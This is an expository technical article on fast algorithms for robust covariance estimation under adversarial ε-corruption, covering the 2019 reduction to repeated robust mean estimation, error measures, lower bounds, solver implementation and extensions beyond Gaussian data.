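# Fast robust covariance estimation: the algorithm of Cheng, Diakonikolas, Ge and Woodruff and its successors

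## The estimation problem and what counts as fast

The covariance matrix of a set of measurements records how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together. For d measurements it is a d × d matrix Σ, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere. Much of multivariate statistics starts from this matrix, which is easy to estimate from clean data. Robust covariance estimation is the task of estimating Σ when a small fraction of the data is wrong. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) motivate the problem with biological datasets, where natural outliers are common, and data poisoning, where someone plants false records to degrade a machine-learning model.

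The first polynomial-time methods for handling such data in high dimensions appeared in 2016 and were slow. In *Faster Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Covariance Estimation*, Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2019) reduced the running time to nearly that of the ordinary, non-robust estimate, at least when the fraction of bad data is a fixed constant. A year later, in *Robust Gaussian Covariance Estimation in Nearly-Matrix Multiplication Time*, Li and Ye (2020) removed the main remaining inefficiency.

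### Covariance, and what one bad point does to it

Suppose the data are Gaussian with mean zero. Each sample X is a column of d numbers, XXᵀ is the d × d matrix of all products of pairs of its coordinates, and Σ is the average of XXᵀ over the distribution. The obvious estimate from N samples is the empirical covariance, the plain average

Σ̂ = (1/N)(X₁X₁ᵀ + … + X_N X_Nᵀ).

Assuming that the mean is zero loses little generality, because the difference of two independent samples, divided by √2, has mean zero and the same covariance. Pairing the samples this way at most doubles the fraction of bad samples.

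When d = 1, the covariance matrix is a single variance, and the estimate is the average of the squared samples. If we draw 1,000 samples from a Gaussian with variance 1 and change one of them to 1,000, its square is a million, which adds 1,000 to the average. The estimate is then about 1,001, although the true variance is 1. Larger bad values can make the error arbitrarily large.

In one dimension, the interquartile range gives a simple robust estimate of spread. It is the width of the middle half of the sample, about 1.35 standard deviations for a Gaussian, and it hardly changes when someone tampers with one point in a hundred. No equally simple method works in high dimensions. A sample from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions has length close to √1000, about 32. Suppose 1% of the points are replaced with points at exactly that distance, all in the same direction v. Each has an ordinary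 length, but together they add about 10 to the variance along v, which should be 1. A one-dimensional check along v would expose them, but v is one of infinitely many directions. Diakonikolas and Kane, who discuss the parallel problem of estimating a mean, consider the key difficulty to be that outliers nobody could identify individually can still shift the estimate a long way.

### The adversary

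The standard model of bad data in this literature is ε-corruption. The algorithm specifies a sample size N, and N independent samples are drawn from the true distribution. An adversary inspects all of them and replaces εN with arbitrary points. The algorithm receives the resulting N points with no indication of which ones were replaced.

This adversary sees the whole sample before acting, and it can delete good points as well as add bad ones, for instance by cutting off the true tail in some direction. In Huber's milder contamination model, from the 1960s, the data come from a mixture with weight 1 − ε on the true distribution and ε on some noise distribution, so the adversary only adds points and never sees the good ones. The difference affects how small an error a fast algorithm can reach.

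### Two ways to measure the error

Both error measures use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Additive error is the Frobenius norm of Σ̂ − Σ, compared with the largest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance in the direction of greatest spread. Relative Frobenius error is the norm of

Σ^(-1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(-1/2) − I,

which first rescales every direction by its true spread. Many papers call it Mahalanobis error.

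A small example shows the difference between additive and relative error. Let Σ be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.0001, and let the estimate have entries 1 and 0.0002. The additive error is 0.0001, which is small compared with the largest eigenvalue, 1. The relative error is 1, because the estimate doubles the second variance. Gaussians with the same mean and these two covariances assign some events probabilities that differ by about 17 percentage points. If the second variance were a trillionth and the estimate still doubled it, the additive error would fall to a trillionth, but the relative error and the 17-point difference would stay the same.

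The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is the natural measure of error if the goal is to learn the distribution itself. It does not change when the same invertible linear map acts on both distributions, a property that relative error shares but additive error lacks. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018) proved in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* that, for two Gaussians with the same mean and relative Frobenius error r, the total variation distance lies between min(1, r)/100 and 3·min(1, r)/2. The constants do not depend on d, so a dimension-free bound on one quantity gives a dimension-free bound on the other.

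A bound on relative error implies the same bound on additive error, but the converse fails, as the example shows. Li and Ye deny that the additive guarantee has any meaningful statistical content. That is fair when the goal is a small error in total variation, but too harsh in general. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, derived a robust low-rank approximation of Σ from an additive bound, which may be enough for someone who only wants the few directions of greatest spread.

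### How many samples, and how small an error

On clean data, the empirical covariance of N samples has relative error of order d/√N. After rescaling, each of the d² entries is off by about 1/√N, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which gives √(d²/N). Reducing the error to ε therefore takes about d²/ε² samples, and no other estimator needs substantially fewer.

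With corruption, the best possible error becomes ε + d/√N, up to a constant, so more data stops helping once N reaches d²/ε². The ε term remains because an adversary can turn two Gaussians whose total variation distance is of order ε into the same corrupted distribution, and no amount of data from that distribution reveals which one was the original. Estimators that achieve error of order ε, such as the minimum volume ellipsoid, have been known for decades, but computing them takes time exponential in d.

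*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first polynomial-time algorithms whose error does not grow with the dimension. Their error for the covariance is of order ε log(1/ε), where ε is the fraction of the data that is corrupted. When ε is one per cent, the logarithm is 4.6, which is a modest increase over the order-ε error possible without a limit on running time.

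*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) gives evidence that no fast algorithm can drop the logarithm or use fewer samples. A statistical query algorithm submits a bounded function and receives its average over the distribution, correct to within some tolerance, without access to individual samples. Spectral methods, moment methods and local search all fit this description, as did every useful algorithm then known for these problems. Lower bounds for this class need no unproved assumption.

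In the hard cases, the corrupted data look like a standard Gaussian in every direction except one hidden direction, and along that one they still match the Gaussian's low-order moments. An algorithm that compares moments must go to a high order to detect a difference, and in d dimensions there are roughly d^m moments of order m. To get error substantially below ε log(1/ε), meaning of order ε log(1/ε)^(1−c) for a fixed c > 0, a statistical query algorithm therefore needs resources that grow like d raised to a power of log(1/ε). The exponent grows as ε shrinks, so no fixed polynomial bounds these resources. This holds even for spectral error, which measures only the worst direction and is never larger than Frobenius error. It does not hold in Huber's milder model, where an algorithm with a running time only slightly worse than polynomial in 1/ε reaches error of order ε.

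The d² samples are necessary for relative Frobenius error even with clean data, however much computation is available. Lower bounds on algorithms only matter for a weaker goal, such as estimating the variance in every direction to within a factor of two. About d samples contain enough information for that, but any statistical query algorithm must either draw nearly d² samples or take time exponential in a power of d.

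This barrier has an exception when corruption is rare. In *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator*, Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi (2025) achieved constant relative error in the worst direction from roughly d samples, in polynomial time, provided ε is well below 1/√d. For d = 1,000 that threshold is about three per cent before logarithmic factors, and above it their estimator fails badly. For relative Frobenius error at constant ε, a sample of size d²/ε² and an error of ε log(1/ε) remain the sensible targets, and only the running time is left to improve.

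### Setting the clock

At constant ε, the input consists of N·d numbers, or about d³, so any method that reads all its data takes at least that long. The fair benchmark is T(N, d), the time needed to compute the empirical covariance by multiplying the d × N matrix of samples by its transpose. The schoolbook method computes d² entries with N multiplications each, or about d⁴ in total.

Fast matrix multiplication does better. The exponent ω is the smallest number such that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω arithmetic operations, or more exactly the infimum of the exponents that work. The exponent ω(1,2,1) is the same thing for an n × n² matrix times an n² × n matrix, which is exactly the shape of the covariance computation when N = d². Cutting the long matrices into n square blocks shows that ω(1,2,1) is at most ω + 1, about 3.37 with the value of ω available in 2019. Algorithms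 designed for the rectangular shape had already reached 3.26. For smaller ε one splits the samples into 1/ε² batches of d² and adds the results, so T(N, d) was about d^3.26/ε². (Both exponents have since come down, ω to 2.25 and ω(1,2,1) to at most 3.125 by the bound of Uznański (2026), in *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products*.)

The robust methods of 2016 were much slower than this. The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues works in rounds. In each round, either the current estimate is already good or a spectral test finds and discards suspicious points, most of them bad. Cheng and colleagues put its running time for covariance at N²d or more, which is d⁵ at constant ε. The method of Lai and colleagues repeatedly splits the space in half, computes the estimate in the half where outliers can do little harm, and recurses on the other. For covariance the space has d²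 dimensions, one for each pair of coordinates, so every level of the recursion decomposes a d² × d² matrix. That takes time d^(2ω), or d^4.74 with the bound on ω known in 2019. The guarantee is also weaker, with an additive error of order √(ε log d). It applies to a noise model in which the adversary controls a random fraction of the points and cannot choose which good ones to delete.

| Method | Error guarantee | Growth at constant ε | At d = 1,000 |
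|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (2016) | relative, ε log(1/ε) | d⁵ or more | 10^15 |
| Dimension halving (2016) | additive, √(ε log d) | d^4.74 or more | about 10^14.2 |
| Empirical covariance | none under corruption | d^3.26 | about 10^9.8 |

The last column is calculated from growth rates alone, without constants or logarithms, so it does not give running times or even operation counts. The omitted constants can be large; those of the multiplication algorithms behind the exponent 3.26 are so large that numerical software does not use these algorithms. The column does show that at d = 1,000 the filter's growth rate exceeds that of the empirical covariance by a factor of more than 100,000, and this factor increases with d.

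### The question and the two theorems of 2019

In *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018) asked whether robust estimators can be nearly as efficient as ordinary ones without giving up sample size or accuracy, and showed that they can for the mean. Earlier robust methods with comparable guarantees took time of order Nd² or more at constant ε. Their method, which repeatedly improves a guess by solving a pair of optimisation problems, takes Õ(Nd)/poly(ε) time, where Õ hides logarithmic factors and poly(ε) is a fixed power of ε. This is close to the time it takes to read the data, which consist of Nd numbers.

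The COLT paper extended the answer to covariance. Both of its theorems concern a Gaussian with mean zero and unknown covariance Σ, an ε-corrupted set of d²/ε² samples (up to logarithmic factors), and an ε below an unspecified universal constant. The condition number of Σ, denoted κ, is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest.

The first theorem gives relative Frobenius error of order ε log(1/ε), with high probability, in time

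Õ(d^3.26 log κ)/poly(ε).

The second gives additive error of order ε log(1/ε) times the largest eigenvalue of Σ, in time

Õ(d^3.26)/poly(ε).

So the second algorithm avoids the factor log κ but has the weaker guarantee. Avoiding this factor makes little difference unless Σ is very badly conditioned, because ln κ is only about 14 even at κ = 10⁶.

At constant ε, both running times match the 2019 running time for computing the empirical covariance up to logarithmic factors, which was the goal. But the proof gives a factor of 1/ε⁸, which grows quickly as ε shrinks. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the expression d^3.26/ε⁸ is about 10^25.8, while the old filter's N²d is 10^23. On these formulas, the new algorithm is faster than the filter when ε is constant and d is large, but it can be slower at the low corruption levels a practitioner might hope to have.

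## Turning covariance estimation into repeated mean estimation

The 2019 algorithm of Cheng and colleagues turns covariance estimation into mean estimation, for which a fast method already existed. It solves the mean estimation problem several times, each time in better coordinates.

### A mean in d² dimensions

For a sample X, let Z = X ⊗ X be the vector of all d² products of pairs of coordinates. Z is the matrix XXᵀ written as one long column, so its mean is Σ written the same way. The Euclidean distance between two such vectors is the Frobenius distance between the matrices, and an adversary who replaces εN of the Xs replaces εN of the Zs. A robust estimate of the mean of Z is therefore a robust estimate of Σ.

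However, a robust mean estimator needs a bound on the spread of the good data. Suppose we know only that no direction has variance above v. An adversary can then put its points at distance √(v/ε) from the mean, all on the same side. These points add only about v to the variance, as good data could, and shift the mean by ε·√(v/ε) = √(εv). An error of this order is unavoidable without further knowledge.

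For Gaussian data, Σ determines the spread of Z. A direction in the d²-dimensional space is a d × d matrix A, and the component of Z along it is XᵀAX. For symmetric A,

Var(XᵀAX) = 2 tr(AΣAΣ),

so the covariance of Z acts on symmetric matrices as 2 Σ ⊗ Σ. (In one dimension this is the familiar fact that X² has variance 2σ⁴.) In the eigenvector basis of Σ, the right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of A, each multiplied by 2λᵢλⱼ, where the λs are the eigenvalues of Σ. If A has Frobenius norm 1, the variance therefore lies between twice the square of the smallest eigenvalue and twice the square of the largest. The procedure uses this in two ways:

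- If no eigenvalue of Σ exceeds 1, Z has variance at most 2 in every direction.
- If every eigenvalue of Σ is within τ of 1, for some τ below 1, the variance of Z is within 6τ of 2 in every symmetric direction.

Cheng and colleagues state the second fact for all d² directions, which is slightly too strong, because XᵀAX is always zero when A is antisymmetric. The slip is harmless because every Z is a symmetric matrix, so the estimation can be restricted to symmetric matrices.

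If we knew Σ, we could multiply every sample by Σ^(-1/2), and Z would have variance 2 in every symmetric direction. Without rescaling, the largest eigenvalue sets the error for all directions. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and a largest eigenvalue of 1, that error is about 0.01, which is too large to be useful in a direction whose variance is 0.0001. We can instead rescale by an upper bound on Σ, and each estimate yields a better upper bound. Below, A ⪯ B means that B − A has no negative eigenvalues; for covariance matrices, this means that the variance under A is at most the variance under B in every direction.

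### A crude upper bound to start from

The procedure discards the εN samples with the largest norm, sums XXᵀ over the rest and multiplies by 2/N to get Σ₀. With high probability, Σ ⪯ Σ₀. At least (1 − 2ε)N good samples remain, since the adversary corrupted at most εN and the trimming removed εN more. With this many samples, deleting any 2ε fraction of the good ones lowers the second moment in any direction by a relative amount of order ε log(1/ε). The remaining good samples therefore contribute at least Σ/2, which the factor of 2 raises to at least Σ. Bad samples that survive the trimming can only increase the sum.

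They cannot push it up without limit. No surviving sample is longer than the longest good one, because otherwise more than εN points would be longer than every good sample, and there are not that many bad points. The squared length of a good sample is at most of order d log d times the largest eigenvalue of Σ. So Σ₀ exceeds the largest eigenvalue by at most a polynomial factor in d. In the direction of least variance, the true value is smaller again by the condition number κ, and the guarantee over all directions is

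Σ ⪯ Σ₀ ⪯ κ·poly(d)·Σ.

The factor κ can actually arise, because an adversary can plant points of ordinary length along the direction where the good data hardly vary. In the earlier example, with d = 1,000, Σ = I and 1% of the points planted along v, trimming does not remove the planted points, so Σ₀ is about 22 along v and about 2 in every other direction. This is a poor estimate of Σ but a good upper bound, and computing it takes one matrix multiplication.

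### Shrinking the bound

Suppose the current bound is Σ_t, with Σ ⪯ Σ_t. Each round of the first phase rescales the samples to Y = Σ_t^(-1/2) X. The good ones now have covariance Σ_t^(-1/2) Σ Σ_t^(-1/2), whose eigenvalues are at most 1, so the products Y ⊗ Y have variance at most 2 in every direction, however badly conditioned Σ is. That is all that the 2018 mean estimator of Cheng and colleagues requires. Its output, reshaped into a d × d matrix M, satisfies

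‖M − Σ_t^(-1/2) Σ Σ_t^(-1/2)‖_F ≤ C√ε

for some constant C. Undoing the rescaling gives the estimate Σ̂ = Σ_t^(1/2) M Σ_t^(1/2). A bound on the Frobenius norm also bounds the error in every single direction, so in the original coordinates Σ lies between Σ̂ − C√ε Σ_t and Σ̂ + C√ε Σ_t. The upper end of this range becomes the next bound, Σ_{t+1}, and

Σ ⪯ Σ_{t+1} ⪯ Σ + 2C√ε Σ_t.

All rounds use the same samples, even though Σ_t depends on those samples and on the adversary's changes to them. Li and Ye, who keep this outer procedure but replace the mean estimator inside it, justify the reuse explicitly. They require that, after the good samples are rescaled by the true Σ^(-1/2), the products have nearly the right mean and covariance, and no small subset distorts either by much. A Gaussian sample meets this condition with high probability, and the condition still holds well enough after any further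 rescaling for every round to work.

To count the rounds, suppose Σ_t ⪯ f·Σ. Then Σ_{t+1} ⪯ (1 + 2C√ε·f)·Σ. While f is large, each round multiplies it by about 2C√ε, which is below 1 if ε is small enough. A starting factor of κ·poly(d) therefore falls to 1 + O(√ε) in O(log κ + log d) rounds.

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and all the constants set to 1, each round replaces f with 1 + 0.01·f. Suppose f starts at 10¹², which corresponds to κ = 10⁶ with a polynomial factor of d² at d = 1,000. It then falls to about 10¹⁰, 10⁸, 10⁶, 10⁴, 101, 2.01, 1.02 and 1.01 in eight rounds. More rounds would not help, because the recursion settles at about 1.01. The true constants are larger. If √ε were multiplied by 10, each round would reduce a large f by a factor of about 10 instead of 100, and the bound would settle near 1.11.

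Kane had discussed a similar refinement in a 2018 talk, but Cheng and colleagues thought that version might need a linear number of rounds.

### Sharpening the estimate

The first phase stops at relative error √ε because it uses only an upper bound on the variance of Z. By the end of that phase, the variance is known more precisely. If Σ ⪯ Σ_t ⪯ (1 + τ)Σ, the rescaled good samples have covariance within τ of the identity, and by the fourth-moment identity, the variance of Y ⊗ Y is within 6τ of 2 in every symmetric direction. Bad points can therefore shift the estimate much less without being detected.

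Suppose they shift the mean by δ in some direction. They make up a fraction ε of the data, so on average they lie δ/ε away from the true mean, and they add at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. An estimator that knows the correct variance to within order τ can detect any larger excess. One more uncertainty remains, because the adversary may also have deleted good points from the tails. Products of Gaussian coordinates have exponential tails, and the most extreme ε fraction of them lies at distances of order log(1/ε), so deleting it changes the variance by about ε log²(1/ε). The bad points escape detection only if δ²/ε is at most of order τ + ε log²(1/ε). Taking square roots gives

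new τ = O(√(ετ) + ε log(1/ε)).

Cheng and colleagues had to prove this guarantee themselves because the sharper of the 2018 estimators assumed an exactly known covariance and thinner, sub-Gaussian tails.

The algorithm now needs few rounds. If we ignore the second term and the constants, each round replaces τ/ε by its square root. This ratio starts at ε^(-1/2), so it takes O(log log(1/ε)) rounds to bring it down to a constant. At ε = 10⁻⁴, it would go from 100 to 10, 3.2 and 1.8. With the second term included, and natural logarithms, the error goes from 0.01 to about 0.0019, 0.0014 and 0.0013. Its floor is just under 0.0013, of which ε log(1/ε) accounts for 0.0009.

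After the last round, the procedure returns Σ̂ without the margin that made it an upper bound. Its relative Frobenius error is at most 1 + τ times the error of M. The same conversion would not be useful early in the first phase, when M is accurate only relative to Σ_t, which may be a trillion times too large in some directions.

### The price of avoiding the condition number

The factor log κ in the running time comes entirely from the first phase, which has to correct the starting bound even in the direction of least variance. The additive variant does not need an accurate bound in that direction. Its basic routine, which I will call the crude estimate, runs the first phase but tracks only the largest eigenvalue of Σ_t. That eigenvalue starts within a polynomial factor in d of the true one, regardless of κ, and O(log d) rounds bring it to within a factor of two. A final mean estimate then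 has additive error of order √ε times the largest eigenvalue.

 

Getting from √ε to ε log(1/ε) takes more work. Scale the data so that the largest eigenvalue of Σ is 1. The algorithm splits the space into three subspaces, according to the size of the variance:

- **Large.** A crude estimate on all the data has error of order √ε. Its eigenvectors with eigenvalues above a constant times √ε span the large subspace.
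- **Middle.** With the large subspace projected out, no variance exceeds order √ε, so a second crude estimate has error of order √ε·√ε = ε. Its eigenvectors with eigenvalues above a constant times ε span the middle subspace.
- **Small.** In the remaining directions the variance is at most of order ε.

The condition number within the combined large and middle subspaces is O(1/ε), so the full two-phase procedure runs there with log(1/ε) in place of log κ. To estimate the covariances between large and small directions, which are still missing, the algorithm multiplies the large coordinates by √ε and the middle ones by ε^(1/4), which brings every variance down to order ε. A third crude estimate then has error ε^1.5, and undoing the scaling divides this by √ε, leaving an error of ε. The final matrix combines the pieces as follows.

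| Part of the matrix | Where the estimate comes from | Order of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Large with large, large with middle | Full procedure on both subspaces | ε log(1/ε) |
| Middle and small, with themselves and each other | Crude estimate with the large subspace removed | ε |
| Large with small | Crude estimate on rescaled coordinates | ε |

The additive guarantee gives no useful information about directions with small variance. At ε = 10⁻⁴, with constants again set to 1, the permitted error is about 0.0009. The estimated variance in a direction with true variance 10⁻⁶ can therefore be about 900 times too large, and the Gaussian with the estimated covariance is then at total variation distance of about 0.92 from the true one. Li and Ye object to additive guarantees because of this case.

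The saving is also smaller than the formulas suggest. In the worked example, the full procedure takes eleven rounds, eight in the first phase and three in the second. By the same count, the additive variant needs about 22, with four for each of the three crude estimates and ten for the full procedure at condition number 1/ε. Each extra round of the first phase handles another factor of 100 in κ, so the additive variant would need fewer rounds only for κ above roughly 10²⁸, far beyond the point, around 10¹⁶, where double-precision arithmetic can no longer resolve the small eigenvalues.

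No published algorithm seems to remove the log κ factor at constant ε while keeping both the relative guarantee and the speed. Li and Ye's running time still contains it. The literature review in *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints* (Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov, 2026) cites the 2019 algorithm for its speed and lists no version without the factor. The paper's error bounds require the eigenvalues to lie between two fixed constants, which keeps κ bounded.

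The nearest result is that of Duchi and colleagues for rare corruption. Their algorithm measures each sample against the second moment of the samples it has not yet removed, so it is unaffected by linear changes of coordinates and does not depend on κ. It takes time (N + d)^(ω + 1/2). Its output has a relative error of at most 1/2 in every direction, so doubling it gives an upper bound within a constant factor of Σ, which would be a good starting point for the first phase. Running the algorithm on a random subsample and passing the result to Li and Ye's procedure should therefore eliminate log κ when ε is well below 1/√d. Neither paper proposes this, and it does not help at constant ε.

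### Data that are not Gaussian

Both phases rely on the fourth-moment identity, which can fail badly even for distributions that seem well behaved. Suppose we multiply a standard Gaussian vector by a random number whose square is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The covariance is still the identity, and every one-dimensional projection still has Gaussian-like tails. But the squared length of a sample is about 0.5d or 1.5d, and in the direction A = I/√d the variance of Z is d/4 + 2.5. At d = 1,000 this is about 252, compared with 2 for a Gaussian. The first phase's error then grows from √ε to √(εd), so it is no longer dimension-free.

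The first phase still works if the variance of Z is bounded. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, a 2022 paper on estimators that use little memory, treats this case separately from the Gaussian case, where it uses the 2019 refinement to achieve an error of ε log(1/ε).

 

The bounded-variance setting of *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) includes, after scaling, vectors whose coordinates are independent and uniform on an interval. The second phase fails for these vectors. If each coordinate has variance 1, its square has variance 0.8, while the Gaussian value is 2. A test calibrated to the Gaussian value therefore lets an adversary add 1.2 to the variance undetected, which is enough to shift the estimate by √(1.2ε). At ε = 10⁻⁴ that shift is 0.011, about eight times the Gaussian error. Recalibrating the test is not simple if an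 unknown linear map has mixed the coordinates, because the fourth moments depend on the directions of the original axes. The covariance does not reveal those directions, since after rescaling it is the identity however the axes are turned.

Elliptical distributions avoid this problem because they are linear images of distributions that look the same in every direction. They include the Gaussian, the multivariate Student t and the Cauchy, which has no covariance. The target is therefore the scatter matrix, which is proportional to the covariance whenever one exists. *Nearly Optimal Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation Beyond Gaussians* (Novikov, 2025) estimates the scatter matrix with relative Frobenius error of order ε log(1/ε) from d²/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the Gaussian guarantee.

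The method first projects every sample onto a sphere. This removes the samples' random lengths, which caused the trouble in the mixture above, so the projected data have the same distribution as projected Gaussian data with the same scatter matrix. The projection slightly distorts the eigenvalues. Once the data are well scaled, the distortion is of order 1/d in each direction and 1/√d in Frobenius norm, so the Frobenius guarantee requires ε to be at least of order log d/√d. The trace of the scatter matrix must also be at least of order log d times its largest eigenvalue, which rules out data concentrated in a few directions.

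The algorithm then computes three estimates, each from fresh samples, and uses each one to rescale the data for the next. The first achieves a small constant error in the worst direction, and the second reduces that error to ε log(1/ε). The third reaches the same error in Frobenius norm, but it needs the second rescaling to bring the fourth moments of the projected data close enough to a known reference. Recovering the covariance itself also requires its overall scale, which Novikov estimates from the average squared length of the samples. The full Frobenius guarantee requires quadratic forms in the data to concentrate about as tightly as they do for Gaussian data. For the multivariate Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the algorithm achieves error ε log(1/ε) only in the worst-direction norm.

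Novikov's algorithm is slower than the Gaussian one. Novikov proves that it runs in time polynomial in the number of samples but does not give the exponent. The first two estimates use degree-4 sum-of-squares relaxations, which replace an intractable search over directions with a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. The unknown matrix has about d⁴ entries, so just writing it down takes longer than the d^3.26 of the Gaussian algorithm at constant ε. For broader classes, the known guarantees are weaker still. Under a Poincaré inequality, which limits how much smooth functions of the data can vary, earlier sum-of-squares methods get a dimension-free relative Frobenius error in polynomial time, but they need a quasi-polynomial number of samples to bring the error close to ε.

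## Carrying out each round without writing down the products

Each round of the Gaussian procedure reduces to robustly estimating the mean of the vectors Zᵢ = yᵢ ⊗ yᵢ, where yᵢ is the i-th sample after rescaling. Each vector has d² entries and there are about d²/ε² of them, so listing them takes about d⁴/ε² steps. At d = 1,000, that is about 170 times the d^3.26/ε² steps needed to compute the empirical covariance. The 2018 mean estimator, if applied unchanged, would start from this list. The 2019 algorithm avoids the list by changing the estimator's inner steps to work directly on the yᵢ.

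### Testing a guess and moving it

The mean estimator of Cheng and colleagues starts from a guess ν and tests it by reweighting the samples. Suppose the data are scaled so that the good samples have variance about 1 in every direction. Each sample gets a weight wᵢ. The weights sum to 1 and none may exceed 1/((1 − ε)N), so a weighting can ignore at most a fraction ε of the data. A semidefinite program (SDP) finds the weights that minimise the largest eigenvalue of

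Σ wᵢ (Zᵢ − ν)(Zᵢ − ν)ᵀ.

This eigenvalue is the largest weighted mean square distance from ν along any single direction.

If ν lies at distance r from the true mean μ, the good samples have mean square distance 1 + r² from ν along the line through μ and ν, and 1 in the perpendicular directions. Equal weights on the good samples therefore give a value near 1 + r². No permitted weighting gives a much smaller value, because dropping a few good samples barely changes their average. We can therefore estimate r from the optimal value without knowing μ.

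When the value is close to 1, the algorithm stops and returns the weighted average of the samples. As in the second phase, bad samples that shifted this average by δ would have added about δ²/ε to the value, so a low value rules out a large shift. The average is also much more accurate than the guess that led to it. If the cutoff is 1 + c, a guess with an error of about √c can pass, but the average then has an error of only about √(εc), which is ten times smaller when ε = 0.01.

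When the value is well above 1, the algorithm turns to the dual SDP. Its unknown is a d² × d² matrix B with trace 1 and no negative eigenvalues, in effect a set of perpendicular directions with weights that sum to 1. The dual maximises the average of the smallest (1 − ε)N of the numbers (Zᵢ − ν)ᵀB(Zᵢ − ν). Bad samples cannot inflate this average, because it never exceeds the average over the good samples, which is about

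1 + (μ − ν)ᵀB(μ − ν).

The total includes the 1 for every B, because B has trace 1. It reaches 1 + r² only if B puts most of its weight on the direction from ν to μ. In the 2019 version of the argument, Cheng and colleagues show that the top eigenvector of B is within 30 degrees of that direction. A step of length r along this eigenvector would leave the new guess at most 0.52r from the mean, and the proof guarantees 0.75r after allowing for errors in r and in the solver. The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the algorithm tries both and keeps the point with the lower SDP value. The first guess is off by at most a polynomial factor in d, so O(log d) moves are enough.

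### Inside the solver

General-purpose SDP solvers would be impractical with d⁴ unknowns, but these two programs can be rewritten as a packing SDP and its covering dual, a special class with much faster solvers. The rewritten version maximises the total weight subject to a fixed upper bound on the largest eigenvalue. Binary search then finds the bound at which the total reaches 1.

The total weight has to be accurate to within a fraction of ε. A solver accurate only to 10% could stop at a total of 0.9, and the weights, once rescaled to sum to 1, would leave out a tenth of the data, which is ten times too much when ε = 0.01.

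The 2019 algorithm uses a solver by Peng, Tangwongsan and Zhang, which starts from small weights and raises them over many rounds. Let Ψ be the matrix Σ wᵢ (Zᵢ − ν)(Zᵢ − ν)ᵀ for the current weights. In each round, every sample gets a score

(Zᵢ − ν)ᵀ exp(Ψ) (Zᵢ − ν) / tr exp(Ψ),

and the solver raises the weights of samples with low scores. (A further diagonal block enforces the cap on the weights and costs little.) The matrix exponential keeps the eigenvectors of Ψ and replaces each eigenvalue λ with e^λ. Directions in which the weighted samples already spread widely therefore dominate the score, and a sample that would widen them further scores high.

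The solver works with scores that are accurate to within a factor of 1 ± ε. But Ψ has d⁴ entries, which would take eight terabytes to store in double precision at d = 1,000, and its exponential has as many entries.

### Two identities

Everything the solver does with Ψ reduces to two operations on the product vectors, and both can be done without writing the vectors down. Let Y be the d × N matrix whose columns are the yᵢ.

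The weighted sum Σ sᵢZᵢ, for any N numbers s₁, …, s_N, is the d × d matrix

Y diag(s) Yᵀ

written as a column. Computing it means scaling the columns of Y and multiplying a d × N matrix by an N × d matrix, just as for the empirical covariance.

The reverse operation takes a vector v with d² entries and computes its inner product with every Zᵢ. If V is v reshaped into a d × d matrix, these inner products are the N numbers yᵢᵀVyᵢ.

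For example, when d = 2 and the samples are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), the product vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2, 4). With s = (2, 3, 1), their weighted sum is (6, 5, 5, 7). The same sum can be computed from Y alone. The rows of Y are (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 2), and scaling the columns by 2, 3 and 1 turns them into (2, 3, 1) and (0, 3, 2). The inner products with the original rows are 6 and 5 for the first scaled row, and 5 and 7 for the second.

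For the reverse operation, let V have rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), so v = (1, 2, 2, 3). The inner products of v with the three product vectors are 1, 8 and 21. We can also compute these values from Y. The columns of VY are (1, 2), (3, 5) and (5, 8), and their inner products with the matching samples are again 1, 8 and 21.

If Z is the d² × N matrix of all the product vectors, the weighted sum is Zs and the reverse operation is Zᵀv. By the transposition principle, the two take about the same number of arithmetic operations. Reversing any arithmetic circuit that computes Zs for every s gives a circuit of about the same size for Zᵀv. Copying a number becomes adding two numbers, adding becomes copying, and multiplication by a constant is unchanged. Li and Ye use the same fact under the name Tellegen's theorem. In the worked example, the equal operation count can also be shown directly, because VY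 is a d × d matrix times a d × N matrix, and that product has long been known to take as many operations as a d × N matrix times an N × d one.

Multiplying Ψ by a vector u now takes three steps:

1. Compute the inner product of u with every Zᵢ − ν, which is yᵢᵀUyᵢ minus a constant, where U is u reshaped.
2. Multiply the i-th result by wᵢ.
3. Add up the vectors Zᵢ − ν with these coefficients, which is a weighted sum of the Zᵢ minus a multiple of ν.

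The total is about d^3.26/ε² operations, and the largest object in memory is Y.

### From Ψ to its exponential

The scores depend on exp(Ψ), which a polynomial in Ψ can approximate. The terms x^k/k! in the Taylor series of e^x grow until k reaches x, so the degree must be at least on the order of the largest eigenvalue of Ψ, which can reach order (log d)/ε inside the solver. A polynomial p of about this degree approximates exp(Ψ/2) to within a factor of 1 ± ε, and applying p(Ψ) to a vector takes as many multiplications by Ψ as the degree of p.

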